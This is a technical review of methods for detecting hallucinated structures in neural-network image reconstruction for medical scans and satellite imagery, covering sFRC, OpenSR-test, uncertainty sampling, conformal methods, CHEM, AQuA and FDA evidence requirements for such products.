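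The last step is to set a threshold for crossing too early. People mark false structures in a few sample images, and the program finds the crossing point of each marked patch and sets the threshold just above the highest one. If three marked patches crossed at 0.28, 0.31 and 0.35, the threshold would be slightly above 0.35, and the program would draw a red box around every new patch that crossed at or below it. This rule catches all the marked examples, but it doesn't limit false alarms because the threshold is set without using any faithful patches.

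For CT, the threshold was initially 0.35 cycles per millimetre. Kc and colleagues lowered it to 0.33 because the program still detected all three kinds of error they had marked: plaque-like spots, indentations and distorted shapes. This threshold corresponds to a pattern that repeats about every 3 millimetres. The coarse input could show patterns down to about 3.8 millimetres, and the full-resolution image down to about 1 millimetre. A patch therefore passes if it matches the reference down to 3 millimetres, regardless of its finer detail.

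### Results on CT and MRI scans

The CT test used SRGAN, the network that had produced the double bowel loop, and SR-WGAN, a more advanced GAN. Kc and colleagues trained both on scans of six patients and tested them on two versions of a seventh patient's scan, one made with a smooth filter that suppresses noise and one with a sharp filter that emphasises edges. The networks had trained only on smooth images, so the sharp ones were out-of-distribution. Each version had 188 images of 64 patches each, or 12,032 patches.

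| Method | Flagged, smooth scans | PSNR, smooth | Flagged, sharp scans | PSNR, sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRGAN | 451 (3.7%) | 36.7 | 787 (6.5%) | 33.7 |
| SR-WGAN | 502 (4.2%) | 39.9 | 901 (7.5%) | 36.1 |
| Simple interpolation | about 4,430 (36.8%) | 33.9 | about 4,690 (39.0%) | 32.9 |

Both networks had at least 70% more flagged patches on the sharp scans, as expected with unfamiliar data. SR-WGAN had the better PSNR on both versions, but sFRC flagged 11% to 14% more patches in its images than in the other network's. Kc and colleagues think SR-WGAN may have hallucinated more or caused more false alarms, and one of its images contains an apparent example of each. Both networks showed a small amount of fat as air, an error that could matter a great deal to a patient because radiologists look carefully for even small amounts of air where there should be none.

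The MRI test used brain scans of five children. Kc and colleagues tuned the method on one scan so that what it flagged matched a map made with the null-space approach of Bhadra and colleagues. They then tested it on 196 patches of 48 × 48 pixels from the other four scans.

| Reconstruction | Measurements used | Flagged patches | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | All | 2 | 0.96 |
| Conventional | Half | 22 | 0.95 |
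| Conventional | A third | 60 | 0.92 |
| U-Net | A third | 43 | 0.93 |
| Sparse regularisation | A third | 42 | 0.93 |

With a third of the measurements, the U-Net reduced the number of flagged patches from 60 to 43, still about twice as many as the conventional method had with half the measurements. Kc and colleagues connect this to the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. Sparse regularisation, which uses no neural network, did about as well as the U-Net. The U-Net was trained on adults' scans, which may have raised its count.

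In a third test, a recent network called PAIL rebuilt an abdominal CT image from only 36 viewing angles. sFRC flagged nothing with the earlier threshold of 0.33 and 64-pixel patches. Kc and colleagues then raised the threshold to 0.50, which requires agreement down to 2 millimetres, and reduced the patches to 48 pixels. With these settings, sFRC flagged several regions, and a medical officer helped confirm errors in them, including false dark bands and a smoothed bowel wall. The result for the same image depended on the threshold and patch size, so a result with no flags means little unless the developer also reports these settings.

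### What the flagged patches include

sFRC flagged more than a third of the patches in images made by simple interpolation. Interpolation adds no fine detail, so most of those flags must come from blur. The program detects any local mismatch and does not separate fabricated features from removed ones, so SRGAN's 3.7% is not the share of patches with an invented structure. The 64 patches also cover the whole square image, including the air around the patient, so the rate within the body is probably higher.

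The CT threshold came from five images of the test patient. Neighbouring slices of one abdomen show much the same organs, so the test demonstrates that a threshold works on other slices from the same person, but gives much weaker evidence about other patients. This objection applies less to the increase from smooth to sharp scans, because both used the same threshold.

Kc and colleagues also found false structures that sFRC had missed. Some were spread across several patches, with too little in any one patch to trigger a flag, although sFRC caught them in nearby slices. In an MRI scan, it missed damage to the fornices, two thin bundles of nerve fibres. Both sFRC and the null-space approach missed an area where the grey matter looked too thick. The FDA catalogue describes the overlap between the two methods as full, but the paper shows regions that only one of them found.

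The rate at which sFRC misses errors is unknown because the medical officer mainly reviewed patches the program had already flagged. The officer found real errors in nearly all of them. Measuring the miss rate would require several readers to mark errors across whole images without seeing the flags. Kc and colleagues propose a study of this kind as future work.

The formula also misses uniform changes in contrast, because doubling or halving the strength of every pattern in a ring leaves the correlation unchanged. If a lesion in otherwise uniform tissue fades to half its contrast, the correlation stays at 1, apart from the effect of noise, and the program does not flag the patch. Removing the lesion completely would cause a mismatch, but a doctor could also overlook a faded lesion.

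According to the catalogue, the right threshold can differ between parts of the body and types of scan. It also lists MRI-to-CT translation as a possible but not yet validated use of the method. The method is therefore unproven for the tumour errors that Cohen and colleagues described.

### The Hallucination Index

Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, compare collections of images. They restore the same object many times, each time from measurements with fresh noise, and compare the spread of results with a reference that contains no machine-learned content: the true image with ordinary noise added. The index is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, p and q:

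H = √(1 − ∫√(p × q))

The index is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In a test on 1,000 electron-microscope images of brain tissue, with 64 noisy measurements of each, running more steps of a diffusion model reduced the squared error but raised the index. A developer who looked only at squared error would have chosen the strongest denoising, which produced the most hallucination by this measure.

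The index has a narrow range of use. Tivnan and colleagues assume that errors follow a bell curve and behave the same way across the image. They also acknowledge that methods designed to produce noise-free images always score 1.

Kc and colleagues object that the faithful areas dominate any single number for a whole image, as they do with PSNR. On their MRI scans, the Hellinger distance was 0.230 for the U-Net and 0.264 for the conventional image from complete data, so the U-Net scored better even though it had 43 flagged patches and the conventional image had 2. The comparison is a little unfair to Tivnan and colleagues, who designed the index for diffusion models and tested it only on those. But the objection about averaging is sound, and Xia and colleagues, in the DREAM statement on nuclear medicine, also recommend calculating the index over smaller patches.

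### OpenSR-test for satellite images

*A Comprehensive Benchmark for Optical Remote Sensing Image Super-Resolution* (Aybar, Montero and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenSR-test, a program that tries to separate the errors that sFRC combines. It first checks consistency by shrinking the sharpened image back to the resolution of the Sentinel-2 original and measuring how much brightness, colour balance and position have changed. One diffusion model built for ordinary photographs moved features by more than 10 metres.

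An invented shed can pass this check if it blurs away when the image shrinks. The program therefore also compares three images at full size: the input enlarged by interpolation, the sharpened output, and a real high-resolution reference. For each pixel or patch it calculates two ratios:

a = distance(output, input) / distance(input, reference)

b = distance(output, reference) / distance(input, reference)

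A small a means that the output has added little to the input, and a small b means that it is close to the truth. If both are large, the network has added something that neither image contains. Three scores express this:

omission = a + b × (1 − e^(−0.8(a + b − 1)))

improvement = b + a × (1 − e^(−0.8(a + b − 1)))

hallucination = e^(−0.4ab)

The lowest score decides the label. Aybar and colleagues chose the constants 0.8 and 0.4 by trial, with the agreement of three remote-sensing experts.

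Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 in the enlarged input and 120 in the reference, because of a bright roof. The table shows the result for four possible outputs.

| Output | Omission | Improvement | Hallucination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.96 | Omission |
| 118 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.96 | Improvement |
| 130 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 0.74 | Hallucination |
| 160 | 4.92 | 4.88 | 0.09 | Hallucination |

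The third output shows a real roof with too much contrast, and the program still labels it a hallucination. Because the scores depend on ratios, tiny errors can also get that label. For example, if bare ground has a value of 100 in the input and 102 in the reference, an output of 106 gives the same ratios as the last row, although its error is 4 units instead of 40. ESAOpenSR's *opensr-test*, the project's software page, warns that small brightness changes can add noise to the results for single pixels.

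The next table combines scores from that page with those that *DiffFuSR* reports for its own diffusion model. The first three columns give the share of individual pixels with each label, based on differences in brightness. The last column gives the hallucination score for patches of 16 × 16 pixels, based on LPIPS.

| Model | Hallucination | Omission | Improvement | Hallucination, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
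| SuperImage | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| OpenSR model | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| DiffFuSR | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Latent diffusion baseline | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| SR4RS | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Satlas | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.60 |

In the pixel columns, models that omit less hallucinate more. The scores depend greatly on the choice of distance. With LPIPS, the OpenSR model's hallucination score falls from 0.34 to 0.06, and SR4RS moves ahead of the latent diffusion baseline. A hallucination rate from this benchmark therefore means little unless the distance is also given.

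Satlas has the best omission score, but *DiffFuSR* describes severe artifacts in Satlas's images. A pixel that the program counts as a hallucination cannot also count as an omission, even if a real house has vanished there. The result may also underrate the public Satlas layer, because the benchmark is for networks that work from one image and the Satlas network merges several. Aybar and colleagues at first left out networks that merge images for this reason. The benchmark is also small, with 178 image pairs in its current version.

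Blur raises the hallucination rate in sFRC but lowers it in OpenSR-test, so the two methods' rates are not comparable. An interpolated image gets one of the worst results from sFRC, while OpenSR-test would label its pixels as omissions and find almost no hallucinations.

### Where the reference images come from

Kc and colleagues tested networks by removing data from a complete scan and having the network restore it, as in the fastMRI challenge. The reference and the output come from the same scan, so the patient cannot move between them and they line up exactly, but the test is less realistic. To test a product under real conditions, a hospital has to scan the patient twice, and bowel can move within minutes. A double loop in the output might then be a fabrication or a loop that moved between scans.

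Satellite researchers can shrink a high-resolution image in the same way, but *Multitemporal and multispectral data fusion for super-resolution of Sentinel-2 images* (2023) warns that networks may perform quite differently on simulated and real data. Aybar and colleagues used real pairs from different instruments, which they had to make comparable. They kept only pairs from the same day and discarded cloudy ones. Software found matching points in each pair, rejected any match more than 30 metres out, and aligned the images. They adjusted the colours band by band, dropped pairs that still disagreed too much, and inspected the rest by eye.

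Even after this work, small misalignments can make correct features look fabricated or missing. A house 10 metres square covers 16 pixels if each pixel is 2.5 metres wide. If the network draws the house perfectly but the reference is shifted one pixel to the side, 12 pixels overlap, four appear fabricated and four appear missing. OpenSR-test reduces the problem by aligning each output with its reference before scoring, but this can hide a real error if the network itself moved the house. The consistency check is meant to catch such shifts.

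If an output is perfect except for a shift of about 0.7 millimetres, the CT version of sFRC flags a patch with detail in all directions, because the correlation there falls to 0.5 at the threshold. A patient's MRI and CT can be misaligned by several times that much, so the method could flag most of a faithful synthetic CT. This is one practical reason why sFRC will be hard to validate for translation.

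The ground can change between two images even when they are taken on the same day. If a lorry leaves between the two satellite passes, a network that drew it correctly appears to have invented it. A reference can also be too blurry. All three models in the original benchmark had higher hallucination scores on images from the VENµS satellite, and Aybar and colleagues found that those references looked smoother than the sharpened images. The scores counted correct detail as hallucination when it was missing from the reference.

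## Finding fabricated features when no reference image exists

A hospital that shortens its MRI scans has no complete scan of the same patient for comparison, so it cannot use the patch-by-patch method of Kc and colleagues. Any check has to use only the measurements and the network's output. Because different scenes can give the same measurements, a check can at best give a calibrated probability that a feature is false. About one in ten of the features it rates as 10% likely to be false should actually be false.

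### Repeated sampling

A diffusion model starts from random noise, so two runs on the same input give two different images. If the runs differ exactly where the model fills in detail that the input does not determine, the variation between them shows which parts to doubt.

*Trustworthy Super-Resolution of Multispectral Sentinel-2 Imagery With Latent Diffusion* (Donike, Aybar and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to satellite images. Its model, LDSR-S2, sharpens Sentinel-2 images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. To make an uncertainty map, the program sharpens the same image many times and calculates the standard deviation of the results at each pixel. This takes 10 to 20 times as much computing as sharpening the image once. The map shows an interval of one standard deviation either side of each pixel's value, assuming the values follow a bell curve. Even if they do, and their variation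 reflects the real uncertainty, the interval contains the true value only about 68% of the time.

Donike and colleagues report that wider intervals correlate strongly with actual hallucinations, but they support this with three example images and give no correlation coefficient. The intervals are widest along roads and field boundaries and in forest texture. A simple edge map would also highlight most of those places, so the examples do not show how much more the repeated runs reveal. The three images were aerial photographs degraded to resemble Sentinel-2 data. On a real Sentinel-2 image, the uncertainty map showed low uncertainty over water and more over a bridge and a building, which is plausible, but there was no sharp image to check it against. The sharpening also worked less well on real Sentinel-2 images. Donike and colleagues say the uncertainty maps need further validation, and that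 the only conclusive proof would be better results in the applications that use the images.

#### When every sample contains the same error

Suppose bare ground has a brightness of 100 and a roof 150, and the model produces ten sharpened images of the same place. If five of the ten images show a building, the standard deviation of the brightness at that spot is 25. If only one does, it is 15. If all ten show the building, the standard deviation is zero, whether or not the building exists.

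One example from Donike and colleagues shows the opposite error. A faint line ran diagonally across a field, but the coarse image had lost almost all of it. None of the sharpened versions restored the line, so they matched one another in leaving it out.

Iagaru and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in a diffusion model for the same sharpening task. They altered sharp satellite images in ways that barely changed the coarse versions, treated the altered images as the truth, and ran the model 11 times on each. In one example, 7 of the 11 outputs were close to the false detail, and in another, apparently all 11 were. They warn that sampling can make hallucinations look like high-confidence features.

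Variation between samples would also leave some false features unmarked even if the sampler's probabilities were perfectly calibrated. If the coarse image makes a building 90% likely at each of 1,000 places, about 100 of those places will have no building. The probability that ten independent samples all show a building at a given place is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. All ten samples will therefore show a false building at about 35 of the 100 empty places.

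A set of samples can also miss a rare feature entirely. If the measurements leave a 5% chance of a lesion, ten samples drawn with the correct probabilities will all omit it 60% of the time, and 20 samples will all omit it 36% of the time. With 100 samples, the chance that all omit it falls below 1%, but few users could generate that many for every image.

#### Whether the probabilities are honest

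More samples help only if the model draws each possible image about as often as it should. Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024), in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, tested this for five methods, one of them a diffusion model. They simulated a measurement of each image in a test set, had each method define a region of possible images that should contain the true one with a stated probability, and counted how often it did. The stated and actual rates broadly agreed in a few cases, but the methods were generally unreliable. Thong and colleagues also found that a method could restore images accurately and still give poor probabilities, so good image scores don't show that an uncertainty map is right. Newer models may do better, but they would need the same kind of test.

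*When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) traces some of these errors to an approximation. At each step, a sampler must calculate how well a half-noisy image fits the measurement. Doing this exactly means considering every clean image the half-noisy one could become, which takes too much computing, so diffusion posterior sampling uses only their average. If a patch could become either a roof or bare ground, the program tests a blend that matches neither.

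A comparison sampler built from a finite set of training images made the effect visible. Its results approach the correct distribution as the set grows. Compared with this sampler, diffusion posterior sampling gave the measurement too much or too little weight, depending on one setting, and the variation among its images was wrong. It could also invent content that contradicted the measurement, or content that fitted the measurement but resembled no real image. Methods that replace the single average with a bell curve tended to settle on one type of image too early, and then produced the alternatives in the wrong proportions.

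Burns and Fridovich-Keil found such errors even with a simple linear sensor and a measurement that left only one type of answer. Drawing more samples does not correct them, because every sample comes from the same wrong distribution. LDSR-S2 was trained to sharpen with the coarse image as an input, so it does not use this shortcut and their analysis does not apply to it directly.

Other methods predict the uncertainty without repeated runs. Planet's predicted-error layer works this way, but Planet needed sharp reference images to train it. *Self-Supervised Uncertainty Estimation For Super-Resolution of Satellite Images* (2026) describes a network that learns to sharpen images and estimate its uncertainty from bursts of coarse, noisy images alone, which helps where sharp training images aren't available. But if no image in a burst recorded a detail, the training data doesn't contain it, so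 the network can't directly learn how often it gets such details wrong.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction does not require the network's own probabilities to be calibrated. An engineer runs the trained network on held-out images whose true content is known and uses the errors to set an interval.

Suppose an engineer records the error at one position in each of 99 held-out images. When the errors are sorted from smallest to largest, the 90th is 12 brightness units. The engineer then reports the value at that position in every new image as plus or minus 12. If a new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than 12, whatever the network or the pattern of errors.

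The method can be combined with repeated sampling. *Posterior-Variance-Based Error Quantification for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (2022) sets the interval at each pixel using the errors found on held-out images where the samples varied by a similar amount. Even if all ten samples agree at a pixel, the interval need not be zero, because it depends on how wrong the network was in other places where its samples agreed. The interval could still miss a false building, since a 90% interval need not cover large errors that occur at only 3% of the pixels where the samples agree.

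#### Why 90% coverage does not protect a lesion

The guarantee holds on average over all the images to which the method is applied. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a lesion at a given position. The interval could contain the true value for 900 of the 980 patients without a lesion and for none of the 20 with one, and coverage would still be exactly the guaranteed 90%. This is quite plausible if the network usually erases the lesion, because its small errors on ordinary tissue produce a narrow interval that excludes the lesion.

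A stricter target reduces the problem but does not remove it. At 99% coverage, any group that makes up less than 1% of patients can still have no coverage.

An engineer could calibrate separately on patients who have the lesion. That takes at least 9 such patients for a 90% interval and 99 for a 99% interval, each with a trusted reference image. The doctor also does not know whether a new patient has the lesion, which is usually the reason for the scan. Using the wider interval for everyone would be safe, but it might be too wide to help.

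#### When new data differ from the calibration images

The argument about the ranking fails if the new image comes from a different source. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the calibrated interval of plus or minus 12 contains 90% of them. A hospital then installs another scanner, on which the errors are typically twice as large. The same interval now contains only 59% of them, and nothing in the output indicates the change.

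Such changes are common. In the CT test by Kc and colleagues, even a sharper filter raised the number of flagged patches. An interval for LDSR-S2 calibrated on degraded aerial photographs would have no guarantee on real Sentinel-2 images, where the model performs worse. To restore the guarantee, an engineer would have to recalibrate it with reference images from the new source.

### CHEM

Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, apply the conformal method to small patterns instead of pixels. They use wavelets, which describe an image as a sum of patterns that each have a position and a size, and shearlets, which also have a direction and so suit edges. The strength of each pattern is a coefficient. The program calibrates an interval for every coefficient on held-out images. It then takes test images and measures how far each true coefficient lies outside its interval:

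score = max(|output − truth| − R, 0)

where R is half the width of the interval. If R is 0.12 and the output is wrong by 0.20, the score is 0.08. The program caps each score at 1, so that one extreme error cannot dominate, and averages the scores.

Patterns help because a false object usually involves large errors in a few coefficients, while noise with the same total error involves small errors in many. If an artifact of total strength h involves s coefficients, at least one of them has an error of h/√s or more. With a strength of 0.4 and 4 coefficients, at least one error is 0.2 or more, well outside an interval of plus or minus 0.12. With 100 coefficients, every error could be as small as 0.04. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of missing an artifact falls exponentially once its largest coefficient is far enough outside the interval.

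Calculating CHEM requires the true image, so it cannot flag a false structure in a new patient's scan. A developer can use CHEM to choose between networks before release. After release, a user has only the calibrated intervals, which have the limits already described. Each guarantee also applies to only one coefficient at a time. A 256 × 256 pixel image has about 65,500 wavelet coefficients, so at the 99% level that Li and colleagues chose, about 655 could lie outside their intervals in a typical image without breaking the guarantee.

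#### Results on galaxies and photographs

In the first test, networks had to restore 2,232 galaxy images from blurred and noisy versions. A U-Net trained on squared error produced clear false texture, which CHEM identified. Learnlets, a network with about 22,000 parameters compared with the U-Net's 7.8 million, had a similar squared error but a much better CHEM score. Partway through training, the U-Net's CHEM score began to get worse while its training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have trained it for too long.

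In a second test, pre-trained networks sharpened ordinary photographs by a factor of four. Diffusion posterior sampling did better than its rivals on average squared error, but some of its images had very poor CHEM scores. A network called RAM had a worse squared error than the others but one of the best CHEM scores. The calibration set had only 200 patches, cut from 50 photographs, so at the 99% level one or two of the largest errors determine each interval. The guarantee also requires the patches to be independent, and patches from the same photograph are not.

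Li and colleagues compared CHEM's map of one galaxy image with maps from an earlier conformal method, which gives each pixel an interval, and from the null-space approach of Bhadra and colleagues. The pixel intervals were spread over about 98% of the image, while CHEM's scores were concentrated in roughly 2% of it. Only the pixel intervals are available without the true image, but their nearly uniform map gives a reader little idea of where to look. Li and colleagues had adapted the earlier method to work with an existing network, which may have weakened it.

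CHEM's map and the null-space map agreed more often than chance would predict, but of the 1% of pixels each map marked most strongly, at most about one in ten appeared in both. Nobody had labelled the false structures in the image, so the comparison cannot show which map was right.

### A separate checking network

A third approach is to train another network to recognise bad outputs. AQuA, from Aydogan Ozcan's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), sorts virtually stained tissue images into acceptable and unacceptable ones without a chemically stained slide for comparison.

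According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Watching AI*, AQuA was 99.8% accurate on images of human kidney and lung tissue. Its developers also report 98.5% agreement with board-certified pathologists. This agreement suggests that AQuA catches ordinary faults such as poor colour, but it is weak evidence that AQuA catches convincing errors, which pathologists may accept too. More importantly, AQuA detected realistic hallucinations that pathologists had missed in the same images.

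The system's usefulness in a laboratory would depend on how often virtual stains fail. Suppose AQuA is right 99.8% of the time on both good and bad images, and that one image in 1,000 is bad. In 100,000 images, it would catch nearly all of the 100 bad ones but also reject about 200 good ones. Two out of three rejections would therefore be wrong, which may be acceptable if the laboratory can still stain the tissue chemically to check.

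A network trained on known failures may not recognise new ones. UCLA Samueli reports that AQuA also detected types of hallucination absent from its training data. This is encouraging, but UCLA is the developers' own university, and another laboratory's staining network could fail in ways these experiments did not include. Judging the image as a whole may also miss an error that affects only a few cells, even though such an error can change a HER2 result.

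#### A checking network for MRI

Kim and colleagues built a similar detector for brain MRI. It takes the restored image and the original measurement and estimates whether the image contains a hallucination. They trained it on the images they had planted errors in, then tested it on 702 more of these and on the 300 outputs of ordinary restoration networks that people had labelled. The table shows how often it ranks an image with errors as more suspect than one without, where 0.50 is chance.

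| Test images | Detector's score |
|---|---|
| Planted errors that contradict the measurement | 0.91 |
| Planted errors that agree with the measurement | 0.77 |
| Real outputs of restoration networks | 0.73 |

On the real outputs, the detector did better than PSNR, even though PSNR had the true image and the detector did not. It did worse than SHAFE. Its score of 0.73 is too low to rely on for a single patient, because it would rank a sound image as more suspect than a false one about a quarter of the time.

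It is less clear what the detector responds to when an error is consistent with the measurement. Two experts who tried to tell the altered images from ordinary diffusion restorations were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The detector may have learned to spot implausible anatomy, or faint traces left by the procedure that planted the errors. Real outputs would not contain those traces, which could help explain the lower score on those outputs.

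### What each approach can catch

A false shed can agree with the coarse satellite image. If the model draws it in only some runs, repeated sampling will mark the spot as doubtful, but if the model draws it every time, sampling gives no warning. A conformal interval could still be wide there if the network often drew false sheds in similar places in the held-out images. A checking network might flag the shed if its training included similar errors. None of the three methods is dependable if the error is rare and appears in every run.

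A feature that contradicts the measurements is easier, because a simple consistency check can expose it without any of these methods.

The methods differ in how much detail they give the user. Repeated sampling and conformal intervals flag specific regions of an image, and the samples also let an analyst see some of the alternatives. AQuA gives one result for the whole image, which suits a laboratory that can make another slide. A single result would be less useful to a satellite analyst, since almost every sharpened image of a town probably contains some error.

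The methods can be combined, but they may all miss the same error. A network trained without images of a rare disease may erase it in every sample. If the calibration images and the checker's training images come from the same archive as the network's training images, they will probably lack the disease too.

No hospital or mapping agency appears to have published a prospective test of LDSR-S2's uncertainty maps, CHEM or AQuA in routine use. In such a test, the developers would fix the settings in advance, run the method on consecutive cases, and obtain a trusted image for a random sample of them. The sample would have to include cases the method didn't flag, because otherwise nobody could calculate how many errors it misses. The closest thing in routine use is the automated check on synthetic CTs that Nella and colleagues described, but it is meant to protect the dose calculation rather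 than to find a small false lesion.

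## Who must show that an image is faithful

In the US, a company that makes image-processing software for hospitals has to give the FDA evidence about its product before selling it. But much of the evidence behind cleared MRI products concerns noise, sharpness and overall image quality, so radiologists often have to notice false or missing anatomy themselves. A company that sells sharpened satellite images needs no comparable approval, and Planet's terms make the customer responsible for checking every pixel.

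### What a 510(k) review asks

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most radiology devices are in class II and reach the market through a premarket notification called a 510(k). As Delfino and colleagues explain, the maker names a predicate, a device already legally on sale. It then submits data to show that its product is substantially equivalent, meaning as safe and as effective as the predicate for a stated use. The maker does not have to show that every feature in its images is real.

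A product's stated use can be very broad, such as producing images of the whole body. For such products, makers usually submit laboratory tests and overall judgements of image quality, and the FDA asks for sample clinical images in its guidance. Makers generally don't submit data on how well doctors can find a particular disease. A maker that wants to claim its product works for a specific task can test the product on that task, and the FDA-reviewed indications then include it.

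Delfino and colleagues give three reasons for this approach. It keeps the requirements consistent for products of the same type, it avoids the burden of a clinical study for every possible task, and numerical measures can sometimes replace clinical tests. They also acknowledge that a review cannot anticipate every use or every cause of failure. (They were writing for themselves, not stating FDA policy.)

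One of their own examples, a study by Jensen and colleagues, shows that images can score well for overall quality even when readers find fewer lesions in them. The study compared standard CT with low-dose CT reconstructed by a neural network. Three readers gave the network's images a slightly better average quality score, 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, but found only 136 of 161 liver metastases in them, compared with 159 in the standard images. The lower dose may account for some or all of the loss, since the study changed the dose and the reconstruction together. Either way, a buyer who relied on the quality scores would have chosen the images in which readers missed more metastases.

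Comparison with a predicate can also pass a gap in testing from one product to the next. If nobody tested the first product for false anatomy, the maker of a second can match its evidence without such a test, and the maker of a third can then cite the second as its predicate.

### What makers reported

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each cleared device. AIRS Medical, whose entries came first in all three tracks of the fastMRI challenge, sells SwiftMR, which denoises and sharpens finished MRI scans. The FDA (2026) cleared the latest version of SwiftMR on 24 July, with an earlier version as the predicate. The FDA (2025) cleared a competing product, SubtleHD, whose main predicate was also an earlier version of SwiftMR.

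Innolitics, a consultancy, publishes digests of other FDA records. They cover Deep Resolve Boost (the Siemens network that produced the false hip injury) and two products that make synthetic CT images, MRI Planner and ARTAssistant. The table lists the main performance tests.

| Product | Output | Main tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| SwiftMR | Enhanced MRI | Gain in signal-to-noise ratio; gain in sharpness |
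| SubtleHD | Enhanced MRI | L1 error, SSIM and PSNR; noise and sharpness; a reader study of image quality |
| Deep Resolve Boost | MRI from accelerated scans | PSNR and SSIM; visual comparison |
| MRI Planner | Synthetic CT | Dose difference and gamma pass rate against a real CT |
| ARTAssistant | Synthetic CT | Gamma pass rate; geometric accuracy |

To pass its noise test at the lowest setting, SwiftMR had to raise the signal-to-noise ratio by at least 40% in at least 90% of the test data. Suppose a patch of tissue has an average brightness of 100 and typically varies by 10, which gives a ratio of 10. If the network cuts the variation to 7, the ratio rises to 14.3 and the patch passes. If the network also smooths away a faint lesion in the patch, the variation falls further and the ratio usually rises again. The sharpness test required structures to become narrower by 0.13% to 4.5%, depending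 on the setting, but a false edge could be as sharp as a real one.

The SwiftMR test data also came from scanners by seven manufacturers and included images of children. Other deep learning software had already reconstructed 18.8% of the images, so two networks could each have altered them. AIRS Medical says it checked that the earlier processing did not harm anatomical fidelity, but it doesn't explain how in the summary.

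SubtleHD's tests came closer to checking faithfulness, because some patients had both an accelerated scan and a standard one. The developers aligned the two and found that the enhanced images were significantly closer to the standard scans on all three numerical measures. Such averages can still improve when a small lesion disappears, as Delfino and colleagues showed by adding a lesion to a brain scan.

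Siemens submitted no clinical trials of Deep Resolve for several of its scanners. Innolitics' *MAGNETOM Amira; MAGNETOM Sempra* reports that the company used retrospective sets of 26,473 and 13,977 image slices for those two models. The digest for two newer models, Innolitics' *MAGNETOM Flow.Ace; MAGNETOM Flow.Plus*, lists training sets, the largest with more than a million slices, but no score that the network had to reach. For another pair of scanners, Innolitics reports that the most important test was a visual comparison of sharpness, noise and a known type of artifact. Reviewers who look for these could easily approve an image with a convincing false structure. This may help explain how a product could pass its tests and still produce the new artifacts that Hakim and colleagues found.

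The synthetic CT evidence fits its purpose better, because the tests measure the radiation dose that the image is supposed to predict. The test for MRI Planner required that in 99% of cases no part of the dose map differ from the real CT's by more than 1 gray or 5%. The average error in the target was 0.02% for the pelvis. ARTAssistant was trained on 560 image sets from China and passed its tests on 247 from the United States, which is some evidence that it works on patients unlike those in its training data. Other summaries give less detail. For example, when one maker replaced an atlas-based method with deep learning in 2021, the record on Innolitics did not give the size of the training set.

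These summaries condense longer submissions, so FDA reviewers may have seen tests for false structures that the public versions leave out. A hospital choosing between products usually can't see those submissions, and it can't use the published tests to compare how often each product adds or removes a feature.

### What the FDA's advisers recommended

In November 2024 the FDA asked its new Digital Health Advisory Committee how to regulate devices that use generative AI. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee recommended that evidence submitted before sale include hallucination rates, the severity of errors, estimates of uncertainty and the results of stress tests. It also wanted makers to submit a plan to monitor the product after sale. It said users should know when they are looking at AI output, perhaps through a label on the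 image. The committee also said that the amount of evidence should depend on the device's risk, and that makers, hospitals and doctors share responsibility.

A rate of this kind would fill the main gap in the public summaries. It would need a definition, since the same image can have a high rate under one method and a low rate under another. In its question to the committee, the FDA mentioned two familiar measures for generated images, SSIM and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The false vessels in the fastMRI challenge barely affected SSIM scores. FID compares two collections of images, so, like distribution matching, it gives no information about whether a particular scan shows the right patient.

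The advice is also unclear about which imaging products it covers. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) defines generative AI as models that imitate their input data to produce synthetic content, including images. That definition could cover a GAN that makes a synthetic CT. It less obviously covers a network trained to reduce pixel error, although such a network can also draw a vessel that isn't there. If the rules depend on the label "generative", two products with the same kind of error could face different requirements.

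Members disagreed about who should do the testing, according to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a transcript of the first day. Diana Miller of Medtronic, who represented industry, worried that requiring stress tests for every device would delay useful products, and wanted the tests to depend on risk. Thomas Radman of the National Institutes of Health did not want companies to test their own devices and preferred an independent or non-profit body. He also warned that a benchmark stops working once developers aim for it, as happened with the cycle penalty.

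Pratik Shah, a pathology professor, thought it impractical to give makers all the extra work or to have large numbers of FDA reviewers do it. He suggested a questionnaire in which makers would state how many examples of each relevant disease their model was trained on and where they expected it to fail. This would take little work and would show if the training set lacked a particular kind of tumour, but finding out what the network does with that tumour would still require a test.

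### Draft guidance and optional tools

The FDA has not yet turned this advice into requirements. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering the evidence for a marketing application and the management of a product over its lifetime. The final version was on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it moved to the higher-priority list for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. Even final guidance would create no legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, though a maker that ignores it may find it harder to get clearance.

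In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as a request for comments that changes no policy. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the paper does not specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring, or how the levels relate to the three existing device classes.

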